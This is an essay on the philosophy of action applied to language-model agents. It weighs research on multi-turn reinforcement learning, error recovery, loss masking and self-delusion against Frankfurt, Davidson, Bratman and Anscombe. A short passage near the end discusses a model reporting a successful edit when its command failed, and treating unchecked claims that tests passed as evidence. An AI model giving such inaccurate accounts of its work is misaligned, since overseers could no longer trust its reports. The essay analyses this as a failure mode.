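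Carter discusses two more of Frankfurt's examples. A person's pupils widen when the light fades. This movement is purposive, but the person doesn't guide it, so it isn't an action. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the driver is still in charge of the car because they are ready and able to intervene.

Guidance is therefore a capacity that a system can have without using. A model that completes a repair without problems may have been guiding its behaviour throughout, but a fixed sequence of commands could have produced the same repair. Finding evidence of guidance requires observing what the model does when something goes wrong.

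### Guidance with fixed weights

A policy with frozen weights can still correct course, because each turn depends on the history as well as the weights. In π_θ(a_t | h_t), the weights θ are fixed, but the history h_t grows with each new observation, so the model can change what it does in response.

Compare a model that writes a complete script before seeing any results. It chooses every command from the prompt x alone:

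π_θ(a_1, …, a_T | x)

In the calendar repair, such a script might change the leap-year rule, run the tests and finish. The output would show that the February 2000 test now fails, but the model would never read it. A model that reads each result before choosing its next command can add the missing exception.

The difference can be large even if the model is no better at any single step. Say a repair has four steps, each of which works 90% of the time. A script that runs all four without checking the results succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the model can see each failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole repair about 96%.

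A script can also contain its own corrections, such as restoring the old file if the tests fail. The script makes these corrections as it runs, so it can handle only problems the model foresaw.

Guidance requires a closed loop, where a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it also requires the inputs to affect the outputs. A program that opens every file in alphabetical order meets only the first requirement. Each command determines what the program sees next, but nothing it sees changes which file it opens.

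The condition also doesn't refer to how the system was trained. A model with only single-response training can read test results too, if someone connects it to a sandbox. Even within one answer, it may notice that 2000 is divisible by 400 and revise what it wrote earlier. Single-response training therefore doesn't rule out guidance, but it gives the model no practice in responding to results from outside its own text. The question for multi-turn training is how much that practice adds.

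### Changing one observation

To test for guidance, an experimenter can stop an episode partway, change one observation, and keep the weights, prompt and earlier turns the same. With h for the shared history and o and o′ for the two versions of the observation, the comparison is between

π_θ(a | h, o) and π_θ(a | h, o′)

Because the software samples tokens at random, each version needs many runs. The experimenter then has to check whether the behaviour changes and whether the change serves the goal. A model that apologises after every error message and then repeats the same command responds to the message but doesn't correct its course.

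*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports such an experiment. Models received accurate results, misleading results or none, while the loop, prompt, available commands and sampling settings stayed the same. Models that benefited from accurate results could do worse with persistently misleading ones than with no results at all, so the results affected what the models did next. The harm is compatible with guidance, since a driver who trusts a broken speedometer is still controlling the car, but at the wrong speed.

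Noticing that a tool result is unreliable is another skill. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measures this by taking questions that a model answers correctly without a tool and counting how often a corrupted tool result changes the answer.

Another method interferes with the model's own output. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), software intercepts the model's first command and changes one detail before running it, so that a request about London becomes one about Manchester. The model wrote the right command and can detect the change only from the result. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) instead cuts a recorded attempt short, adds a faulty command at the end and measures whether the model corrects it and completes the task.

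When a run is altered partway through, only the first turn after the change is a clean comparison, because later differences also reflect everything that followed from it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option that a model had chosen on its first step on a website, then ran the model again. In 38% of cases the model responded with a hallucinated choice, which is a plain failure to adjust. By the next step, the original and altered runs were on quite different pages and made the same choice only 28% of the time.

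### Recovery before and after multi-turn training

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* reports that multi-turn training mainly improves recovery from errors. The experimenters compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after multi-turn training, starting both versions from identical situations. One task was FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through holes in the ice, where they could calculate the exact value of each move. The other was DeepCoder-MT, a programming task in which they scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed. For every situation, they sampled 16 outputs from each version and averaged the scores. They then repeated the comparison with a wrong step inserted just before each situation.

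| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained version did better on the next step | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an inserted error in which it did better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success when the trained version continued after an inserted error | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Success when the untrained version continued | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The trained version's ordinary steps were, if anything, slightly worse. The untrained version also recovered fairly often, so some ability to recover existed before training.

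These figures do not prove that training made the model more sensitive to what it observes. For instance, rewriting the whole program at every turn might help after a mistake and do harm otherwise. To rule out such a fixed habit, the experimenters would need to show that the trained model adapts its response to suit each kind of mistake.

The trained models also relied on having enough turns to recover. On DeepCoder-MT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 66.5% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts when it had all ten turns, compared with 56.8% for the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, it solved only 31.5%, while the untrained model solved 42.8%. When the experimenters varied the number of turns during training and told the model how many it had left, the trained model solved 45.5% with the short limit and 66.8% with the full one. The weakness in early steps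 seems to come from always training with a generous limit, and a model can learn to recover in fewer turns.

*ReflectPO* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model with Reinforce++, a reinforcement learning method, reduced the number of errors the model made but left its recovery rate largely unchanged. A method that added reflection on errors raised two measures of recovery by only about 2.5 and 2.7 percentage points over Reinforce++.

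The two findings may be compatible. *ReflectPO* counts errors that each model made itself. If training eliminates the easy errors, the remaining ones are harder to recover from, and an unchanged recovery rate could hide an improvement. Inserting the same error for both versions avoids this problem, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes itself.

Errors that models recover from seem to matter less for the final result. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 attempts that contained errors. Models completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. This is a correlation, and easy tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely. When the same type of error came up twice in one attempt, 79.4% of the second recoveries took no more steps than the first, compared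 with 63.5% for all pairs of errors. This suggests that a model may use an earlier recovery, still in its context, to deal with a later error, even though its weights are fixed.

None of these experiments shows the same altered observation to an untrained model, a model trained by imitation and a model trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning, and then compares their responses. That comparison would separate the effect of multi-turn training from that of seeing many examples of recovery.

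### What success rates leave open

Most research on multi-turn training reports how often models succeed, which is much weaker evidence of guidance. Davidson described a man who shoots at someone, intending to kill him. The shot misses by a mile but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. A reward based only on the outcome would be the same for this shot as for an accurate one.

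Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five kinds of environment, without first training them to imitate successful attempts. On search tasks, a limit of ten turns brought quick gains and then a collapse, while a limit of five was stable but stopped improving. They therefore started with a low limit and raised it in stages. The success rates of the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent, were:

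| Environment | Before training | After staged training |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.76 | 26.00 |
| Deep Search (questions answered with a search engine) | 18.75 | 38.25 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 42.00 | 91.00 |
| BabyAI (finding and moving objects on a grid) | 66.67 | 96.67 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.50 | 57.00 |

These gains are large, but a model could achieve them by correcting its mistakes, making fewer of them, or learning which commands the environment accepts.

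Two example attempts are more informative about guidance. Both models had to find a popular post in a forum called "pittsburgh" and subscribe to it. The untrained model clicked on a piece of text, was told that nothing had changed, and kept clicking the same text until the attempt ended. The trained model reached a "Page not found" error, went back, and opened the list of forums. The right forum wasn't listed, so it used the search box and then subscribed. This is the kind of adjustment that Frankfurt's condition requires, although Xi and colleagues selected the example to illustrate success. In another of their examples, the trained model reached the right page but then wasted its turns on needless clicking and scrolling.

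In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) had models write a short strategy before every command. During training, the software sampled strategies more randomly than commands, so that attempts would differ in approach and not just in detail. It also sometimes showed the model a strategy that had failed in an earlier attempt at the same task and asked for one that avoided its flaws. The table gives success rates on new tasks, in percent. The models trained with ordinary GRPO also wrote strategies, so the difference comes from the more random sampling and the revision of failed strategies.

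| Environment | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Tools in simulated apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The original model solved 69% of the programming problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with Strategy-Guided Exploration, the model solved 73% on average in a single attempt, so it had learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved.

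This reflection happens between attempts, only during training, and changes which strategies the model tries later. Because the model writes a new strategy at every step, it could also change its approach within an attempt in response to a result. Szot and colleagues did not test whether it does, so their results are evidence of better exploration but not of better guidance.

### Behaviour that ignores the observation

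Multi-turn training can also make a model less responsive. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that models in training often drifted towards stock reasoning that varied from one attempt to the next but had little to do with the situation. They call this template collapse. If X is everything the model has in its context and Z is the reasoning it writes next, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

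H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the part that depends on the context, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the context is fixed.

If a model's tests pass half the time, and it then writes one of eight equally common remarks, the remarks have 3 bits of variety. If four of them appear only after a pass and the other four only after a failure, 1 of those bits is information about the result and the other 2 are unrelated to it. If each remark is equally likely after either result, the variety is still 3 bits but the remark carries no information about the result, so developers who monitor only variety would miss the problem.

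To detect the problem, Wang and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each piece of reasoning after each prompt in a batch. Reasoning that depends on the situation should usually be most probable after its own prompt. If the reasoning had fully collapsed, this would happen only 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of reasoning that was most probable after its own prompt fell well before the success rate did, while the reasoning stayed highly varied.

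They trace the collapse to tasks on which all the attempts score about the same, so the reward hardly affects the update. Training objectives often also include terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied, and these terms have the same effect in every situation. When they dominate the update, the model's responses to different situations become more alike. Training only on tasks where the scores varied raised the success rate with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake, but with GRPO the success rate in FrozenLake fell by 3 points.

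A model whose commands followed from stock reasoning alone would fail the guidance condition, because it would issue the same commands whether a test passed or failed. It would still be in a closed loop, since its commands would change the files and determine what it saw next. Template collapse does not show that models behave this way, however. The measure covers only the reasoning, and a model can write a stock phrase and then choose a command that fits the latest result.

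In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks, for example as a file called solution.sh. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, models came across the solution in about 80% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of attempts on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that would return the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%.

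When models saw the solution but didn't use it, their reasoning mostly never mentioned it. Another model read the reasoning from these attempts and found no case in which a model rejected the solution because it suspected a trap. When the experimenters put the solution in the user's prompt instead, the models used it, so they could understand it.

Training by imitation may contribute. A model trained on successful attempts at AppWorld tasks used the solution command at least once in ten attempts on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for a model trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. Engländer and colleagues suggest that in recorded successes the results nearly always fit the plan, so the model learns to look for what it expects. They think reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit, but they did not test this. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b followed up more of the solutions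 it found when it reasoned more, from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest.

The experiment shows that current models respond to results that bear on the current step but often fail to reconsider the whole approach. The paper's conclusion that they work as "open-loop sequence generators" goes too far. The paper itself reports that the models use the environment to fetch the information they expect, and a model that opens a file and then edits the right line is responding to what it read.

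### The thermostat

One objection is that a thermostat also corrects itself. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns on the heating. This adjustment compensates for interference, and the open window does not explain why the thermostat responds as it does, so its behaviour seems to be purposive by Frankfurt's definition. Frankfurt could say that the movement of a person's pupils is not the person's own because the person doesn't guide it. That reply doesn't work for a thermostat, whose regulating mechanism is nearly the whole device, because there is no larger agent that fails to guide it.

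A model's corrections are more flexible than a thermostat's. If the heater breaks, a thermostat keeps sending the same signal. The model looking for the "pittsburgh" forum tried a different method when the first one failed. Flexibility comes in degrees, however, and a heating system with a backup boiler has a little of it.

Anyone who thinks that thermostats don't act should therefore treat guidance as at most one of several requirements. Also requiring learning would exclude thermostats but still include many models with multi-turn training. Someone willing to say that thermostats act in a very thin sense can accept guidance as sufficient, but then it takes very little to be an agent.

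### Corrections by the harness

Another objection is that the harness, rather than the model, may correct the error. If a command fails because of a network fault and the harness automatically reruns it, the model has corrected nothing, and the fault may never appear in its context.

The way the harness delivers an error message can also affect whether a model recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) kept the message the same and varied how the harness delivered it. A model could retry, correct its command or give up, depending on where the message appeared in the conversation. Llama models often stopped if the harness removed the failed exchange from the context. Keeping the exchange and presenting the error as a new user message raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.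 There was no measurable gain on a separate set of 24 tasks, which included errors that produced no message.

This shows that recovery depends on the harness, but not that the harness chooses the correction. When the harness only passes an error message to the model, the model still has to work out what went wrong and write a better command. Similarly, a driver may need glasses to stay on the road, but the driver still does the steering. Whether the harness is part of the system that acts is a separate question.

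Experimenters can measure the contributions of the model and the harness by changing one at a time. *Same Error, Different Recovery* changed how the error was delivered and kept the model the same. The FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT experiments changed the model's weights and started both versions from the same situations. The harness therefore can't explain why the trained version recovered more often, though it may explain part of what both versions could do.

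## Telling one's own doings from events in the world

In the calendar repair, the model's outputs and the sandbox's replies form a single sequence of tokens, and the network processes test output in the same way as its own reasoning. A system that acts should treat the two differently, because test output gives it new information about the program, while its guess about the fault does not.

### Who wrote what

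Markers in the text show where each part begins and ends. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some models use special tokens to set off tool calls, and others use structured text. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes its query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, software runs the search, adds the results between another pair of markers and lets the model continue.

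The wording of a passage doesn't always show who wrote it. If the model in Search-R1 produces neither a query nor an answer, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink.", which is in the first person even though the model didn't write it.

The model has to write some of the markers itself, and training can damage its ability to do so. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes training runs in which the reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. The model had begun to misplace the markers for tool calls and the ends of turns. Eventually, it mostly wrote the marker that opens a tool call and then immediately the one that ends the turn. It no longer produced commands that the software could run, though it had not entirely lost its ability to use tools.

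### The loss mask

The training software also has to keep track of who wrote each token. If i counts all the tokens in a trajectory, the update is

change in θ ∝ Σ_i m_i · A_i · ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1})

where m_i is the loss mask. As *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) sets out, the mask is 1 for the model's reasoning, commands and final answer, and 0 for tool results and retrieved passages. The masked tokens stay in the context, so later turns can still use them.

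The environment's own probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, but the network also gives every token of an observation a probability that depends on its weights. Without the mask, the update would treat the test output as something the model chose to write. It would make that output more likely after a successful attempt, which trains the model to write test results itself, and less likely after a failed one, even though the sandbox really returned it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, adds that unmasked training would reward a model for memorising the databases' contents.

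Two experiments trained models to answer questions by searching, with and without the mask. The figures are average scores on seven tests, in percent:

| Experiment | Model | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| ZeroSearch | Llama-3.2-3B | 36.1 | 34.5 |

The mask helped in all three cases, though the smaller Search-R1 model did slightly better without it on two of the seven tests. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), the mask made no difference on two tests. The effect was more drastic in *Tool-Star* (2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools and reports that the reward quickly collapsed to −1 without the mask. The paper notes that earlier work with a single tool had not found this, and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

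These results show that the mask improves training, but not that models trained without it confuse their own text with the environment's, since long retrieved passages could also disrupt training by adding noise to the update. The mask is part of the training software, and the model never receives it as input. If a trained model can distinguish its own outputs from observations, it has to do so from the markers and the text.

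### Predicting observations on purpose

Masking observations means that the model gets no direct practice in predicting what its commands will do. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, therefore kept the mask for the policy gradient but added a separate term that trains the model to predict the terminal's output:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env

L_env is small when the model gave a high probability to the output that the environment returned. Unlike the policy gradient without a mask, this term makes that output more likely whether the attempt passed or failed.

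Compared with GRPO alone, training with λ = 0.05 raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 2.7% to 5.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A model that had first learned from expert demonstrations gained almost nothing, rising from 7.6% to 7.9%. GRPO alone made the models more successful but hardly changed how well they predicted terminal output. At λ = 0.2, training could collapse into useless commands whose results were easy to predict.

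Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, instead trained models to predict observations as well as commands in the imitation stage that precedes reinforcement learning. Models trained to imitate only the recorded commands became worse at predicting the terminal's output. After the same GRPO training, a 4-billion-parameter model that had also learned to predict observations solved 7.2% of tasks in a single attempt, against 5.6% for one that had not. With 8 billion parameters, the model that predicted observations solved fewer tasks in a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

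Some of the benefit of training models to predict observations can come from the extra training itself, rather than from learning what their commands lead to. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested this by replacing the true observations with mismatched ones during training. Even when the reward carried no information about the environment, models came to solve a wider range of tasks, considered more options and repeated themselves less. *Model What Matters* (2026) found that predicting whole observations was unstable in some settings and sometimes worked less well than ordinary reinforcement learning.

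### Evidence and intervention

A model can predict its environment well and still draw the wrong conclusions from its own outputs. Suppose a model has learned to continue medical records. Half the patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection and half have a viral one. Doctors examine each patient, write down only a diagnosis, and are right 90% of the time. If a record contains the word "bacterial", then

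P(bacterial | doctor wrote "bacterial") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the model has to write the diagnosis itself. It hasn't examined anyone, so it picks one at random and writes "bacterial". The record then looks exactly like a doctor's, and the model gives a bacterial infection a probability of 0.9, though the correct probability is still 0.5. If it adds a second opinion in the same way and the two happen to agree, its estimate rises to about 0.99.

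The mistake also affects how the model responds to real evidence. Suppose a blood test that is right 80% of the time indicates a virus. The probability of a bacterial infection should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If the model has counted its own guess as a doctor's diagnosis, the probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.69, and the model still favours antibiotics.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Doctors' diagnoses are evidence about patients because the illness influences what doctors write. The model's guess has no such link to the illness, so it should count as an intervention, meaning a change imposed from outside the usual chain of causes. In the notation of causal inference,

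P(bacterial | do(write "bacterial")) = P(bacterial) = 0.5

The model should still account for the effects of its outputs. If it deletes a file, it should expect the file to be gone. But it can't learn from the deletion alone whether the file was worth keeping.

The same thing could happen in the calendar repair. Suppose a model has learned from recordings of programmers who opened dates.py because a colleague had told them the fault was there. If the model opens dates.py on a guess, it may then treat its own command as evidence that the fault is in that file. The damage may be small here, because the file's contents soon show whether the guess was right. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the problem to be negligible when observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

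A bandit with five levers illustrates the problem. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time. In three runs of 20 pulls, a program that imitated the expert and treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever twice. When the program treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and came to favour the best lever in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the mathematics explains why the first program tends to repeat itself.

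### Two ways to correct the error

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model chooses its own output and the episode continues from that choice. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training makes the expert's choice more likely. For observations, ordinary prediction training is enough. Because the model practises with its own choices in the history, it learns how much weight to give them.

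A model can't learn to tell its own doings from events in the world from recordings alone, because recordings don't respond to its choices. The distinction is harder still for language models, since the same words can come from the model or from someone else. Three tokens that can each take two values have 8 possible histories, or 64 if each token can also come from either the model or someone else. Role markers can show who wrote what, but a model still has to learn what to infer from that.

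In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that a model can correct the error without an expert by training further on the results of its own outputs. They built a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches always have the same correct setting, and the other five vary. A small network learned from experts who knew the whole code, so in its training data, flipping the last switches always opened the lock. When the network played, it guessed those switches and then predicted that the lock would open.

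They then trained the network on its own games, including the failures. This brought its predictions closer to the real chance of opening the lock, and a measure of the gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way to know the last five settings.

### Whether multi-turn training teaches the difference

Multi-turn training also uses the model's own outputs and their results, so it might correct the same error. In the medical example, suppose the reward is 1 for the right treatment. A model that treats its own guess as a doctor's diagnosis sticks to the guess even when the blood test contradicts it, and succeeds 50% of the time, while a model that ignores its guess and follows the test succeeds 80% of the time. The policy gradient would therefore make following the test more likely.

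But a model could earn that reward by always following the blood test, without distinguishing its own guesses from anyone else's. To reward the distinction, training would also have to include records with real doctors' diagnoses. Doctors are right 90% of the time, so in those records the best policy is to trust the diagnosis over the test. A model can then do best in both kinds of episode only if it responds differently to the same diagnosis depending on who wrote it. Real multi-turn tasks often mix the model's guesses with reliable statements from users and files, but nobody designs them so that this difference affects the reward.

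In the padlock experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained their network to predict whether the lock would open. Multi-turn reinforcement learning with a loss mask instead trains a model only on its own outputs, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that this hardly improves its predictions of the environment. The model could learn to choose suitable commands while its predictions stay as overconfident as before.

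Single-turn training also applies this pressure. If a model guesses a fact early in an answer and then builds on it, a low score for the answer discourages doing so. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may reduce self-delusion for this reason, but they left experiments on language models to future work. Multi-turn training has the advantage that a test result can contradict the guess while the model can still respond.

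Some evidence comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), in which ordinary language models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice, and answered again. A 12-billion-parameter model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence.

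The model's earlier answer gave it no new information about the city, because it could reconsider the question with the same knowledge as before. A person might reasonably trust an earlier answer if they had forgotten why they chose it. The result fits the idea that models treat their own outputs as evidence, but a learned tendency to be consistent would look similar. Kumaran and colleagues also did not compare a model before and after multi-turn training. A more direct test would show both versions the same diagnosis, labeled once as the model's own guess and once as a doctor's, and measure how much each label changed their later predictions.

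### The interface between model and world

Some of what a model needs to know about its own doings is outside the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes current systems as a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime, which corresponds to the harness. The core produces text, and the runtime turns that text into effects and controls things like when to retry a command, what to keep in memory and when to stop. The paper calls the boundary between them the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body, though it makes no claim about minds.

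In a brain, the parts that predict are closely connected to the parts that control muscles and process sensation. A language model, by contrast, learns about the runtime only through text. If the harness blocks the model's edit to dates.py without reporting it, the model may continue as if the edit had gone through.

The cut exists whenever the runtime controls these things, however developers trained the model. But the paper argues that reinforcement learning on tool use can weaken the cut, because the model learns for itself when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover. This training improves "intervention calibration", the degree to which a system's actions and confidence match the real consequences of intervening. A model that has often seen edits fail might learn to reopen a file before relying on a change. This would make it better at finding out what it has done, though it would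 still have to observe the result to know.

### Knowing without observing

People often know what they are doing without looking. Someone writing on a board knows what they are writing, but has to look to find out what someone else is writing. Elizabeth Anscombe made this kind of knowledge central to her account of intentional action. On her view, as Hunter (2015) states it in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, a person acts intentionally only if they know what they are doing, and this knowledge doesn't rest on observation, inference or testimony.

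Anscombe also held that such practical knowledge helps make an action what it is. In one example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water to a house. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping water, and if asked why he is doing that, he can say that he is poisoning the people inside. These answers give the descriptions under which he acts intentionally. If he had no idea that he was pumping water, he would not be doing so intentionally.

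Practical knowledge also sets the standard for the action. If a log records that a programmer changed dates.py when they changed another file, the log is wrong. But if the programmer meant to change dates.py and edited another file by accident, the mistake is in the editing.

Davidson objected that a man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of Anscombe reply that if he can check the copies and press again, he does know that he is making ten copies, even if he never finishes. If he has only one chance, they say, success would be too lucky to count as intentional. A harder case is a man filling one of several cisterns who knows that some are broken, but not which. If his is sound, he is filling it intentionally, though he can't know that he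 is.

A weaker version of the claim requires a person to know what he is doing under only one description, so the man with the carbon copies could meet it by knowing only that he is writing. Hunter argues that Davidson held a view close to Anscombe's, that a person acting intentionally has a belief about that very action. The nervous climber lacks this belief because he doesn't believe he is letting go of the rope. By the weaker standard, a model would need to know only that it is editing dates.py, not that its edit will fix the calendar.

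### What a model might know about its own commands

Suppose a model writes that it will correct the leap-year rule in dates.py and then issues the command. Its statement doesn't report an observation, because the edit hasn't happened yet. If the command changes the wrong file, we would naturally say the mistake was in the command rather than the statement. This looks much like practical knowledge. But it is practical knowledge only if the statement is connected to the action in the right way, and whether a model's stated reasoning causes its behaviour is a separate empirical question.

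The model's probabilities for its next output are another candidate. Before the software samples a command, the model might give "open dates.py" a probability of 0.98. Anscombe quoted Aquinas's description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", and this probability does help cause the output. The network's probabilities for test output have no such effect on the sandbox. But something can influence an outcome without knowing anything, as a die's weighting does when it determines how often the die lands on six. Predicting one's own behavior also doesn't make it intentional, since a person can predict that they will sneeze.

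In a third case, a model reports a successful edit when the command failed. The report is false, so it can't be practical knowledge. It might reflect a real plan that the model failed to carry out, or it might come from self-delusion. In recorded repairs, people usually write "the tests pass" after seeing them pass. If a model writes the same words without checking, it may later treat them as evidence that the tests passed.

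An Anscombean can argue that none of these is practical knowledge, because the model processes its own plan just as it would process anyone else's text. If software inserted the identical plan, with the same markers, the network would compute the same internal states and assign the same probabilities to the next command. On this view, any knowledge the model has of its actions comes from reading, as an onlooker's would. For Anscombe, an agent's understanding is part of the action, not something the agent consults, so a more accurate record of the model's commands would not give it practical knowledge.

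One reply is that people may also know their actions by inference. The philosopher of action Sarah Paul argues that people know what they intend and, because they usually carry out their intentions, quickly and unconsciously infer what they are doing. Anscombe's followers object that this makes people onlookers to their own actions. Even if Paul is right, the comparison helps the case for the model only if the model has intentions to infer from.

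The argument about inserted text also overlooks that, when a network processes a plan, its internal states at each point carry information about which token it was likely to produce next, and later steps can use that information. A model could therefore in principle detect an inserted sentence that it would hardly ever have written, though not one that it would have written anyway. This ability would be closer to recognising one's own handwriting than to knowing what one is writing.

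A different reply is that few people would require an ant to be able to say why it is building a nest before calling it an agent. Anscombe's condition concerns intentional action, so a model that fails it could still have minimal agency.

But animals do seem to need some way to tell their own movements from outside events. Ortega and colleagues compare interventions to a mechanism in the nervous system. When the motor system sends a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then allow for the movement instead of mistaking it for an outside event. Researchers think this may be why people can't tickle themselves. A language model would have something comparable if it discounted its own guesses as evidence while still predicting that its commands will have effects. That doesn't require the kind of knowledge Anscombe described. Experimenters can test whether a model does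 this by changing who a passage appears to come from.

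## Acting for reasons and keeping to a plan

A model may write that it is going to correct the leap-year rule and then issue a command that does so. Those words are the reason for the command only if they helped to produce it. Donald Davidson's theory describes how a reason has to be connected to a single action, while Michael Bratman's is about plans, which connect actions over time.

### Davidson on reasons

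As it gets dark, a woman flips a switch because she wants light in the room and believes that this switch will provide it. Davidson called such a pair of mental states a primary reason. Ferrero, in *Intention*, states the theory roughly as follows. An action is intentional if and only if two states together cause it in the right way:

1. a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as actions that light the room, and
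2. a belief that this particular action is of that kind.

The attitude can be anything from an urge to a sense of duty. Together, the two states justify the action in a weak sense, because they show that there was something to be said for it from the woman's point of view. She may still have had better reasons to leave the light off. Davidson used the argument to analyse what a reason is, and he did not think people go through it in their heads before they act.

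The states must also cause the action. Suppose the woman wants light and also wants to check that a new switch works. Either desire would make sense of what she did, but if only the second caused her to flip the switch, she did it to test the switch. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like the nervous climber.

A model may open dates.py because an error message named the file, or because it always opens the first file in a list. The transcript might look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the error message or the order of the list and see which change affects which file the model opens.

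Davidson's early theory explains little about actions spread over time. In one of his examples, a queen pours poison into a king's ear. Her reason explains the pouring, and the poison then kills him without further action from her. Ferrero points out that the theory leaves out how an intention might guide a long activity or shape later decisions. Davidson at first denied that intentions were separate mental states, but changed his mind in 1978.

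### Bratman on plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that intentions settle what to do and organise what comes after. Suppose a programmer could repair the calendar equally well by correcting the leap-year rule by hand or by replacing it with a standard library function. Once she intends to correct it by hand, she stops comparing the two options and works out how to do it. She also rules out actions that would clash with the plan, such as deleting the function that contains the rule. She can reconsider if something unexpected turns up, but she doesn't start again at every step.

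A system that never settled on a plan would often fail. Suppose each repair takes four turns, and at every turn a model picks one of the two repairs at random. The chance that all four turns go to the same repair is (1/2)³, or one in eight. A reward for a finished repair therefore favours sticking to one of them. Single-response training can also favour keeping to a plan, for example when an essay has to follow its own outline, but the model gets no results along the way that might give it reason to change the plan.

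Sticking to a repair is weak evidence of an intention, however, because the first edit leaves the file half changed, and continuing may be the better option from there. A more informative experiment would have the model announce one of the two repairs before changing anything, then replace that announcement with one that names the other repair. If the model's next commands follow the new announcement, and it still drops the plan when a test reveals a real flaw, the announcement functions as intentions do in Bratman's account.

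A frozen policy computes each turn from its context. A plan can last from one turn to the next if it stays in the context or in notes that the harness returns. Otherwise the model has to work it out again. Keeping to a plan therefore depends partly on the harness, but this doesn't disqualify the model as an agent, since people also write their plans down.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, uses research on reinforcement learning in people and animals to dispute Bratman's order of events. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. To evaluate an end, such a planner has to simulate the means of reaching it, so it selects ends and means together. If so, intentions don't come before planning or mark a switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

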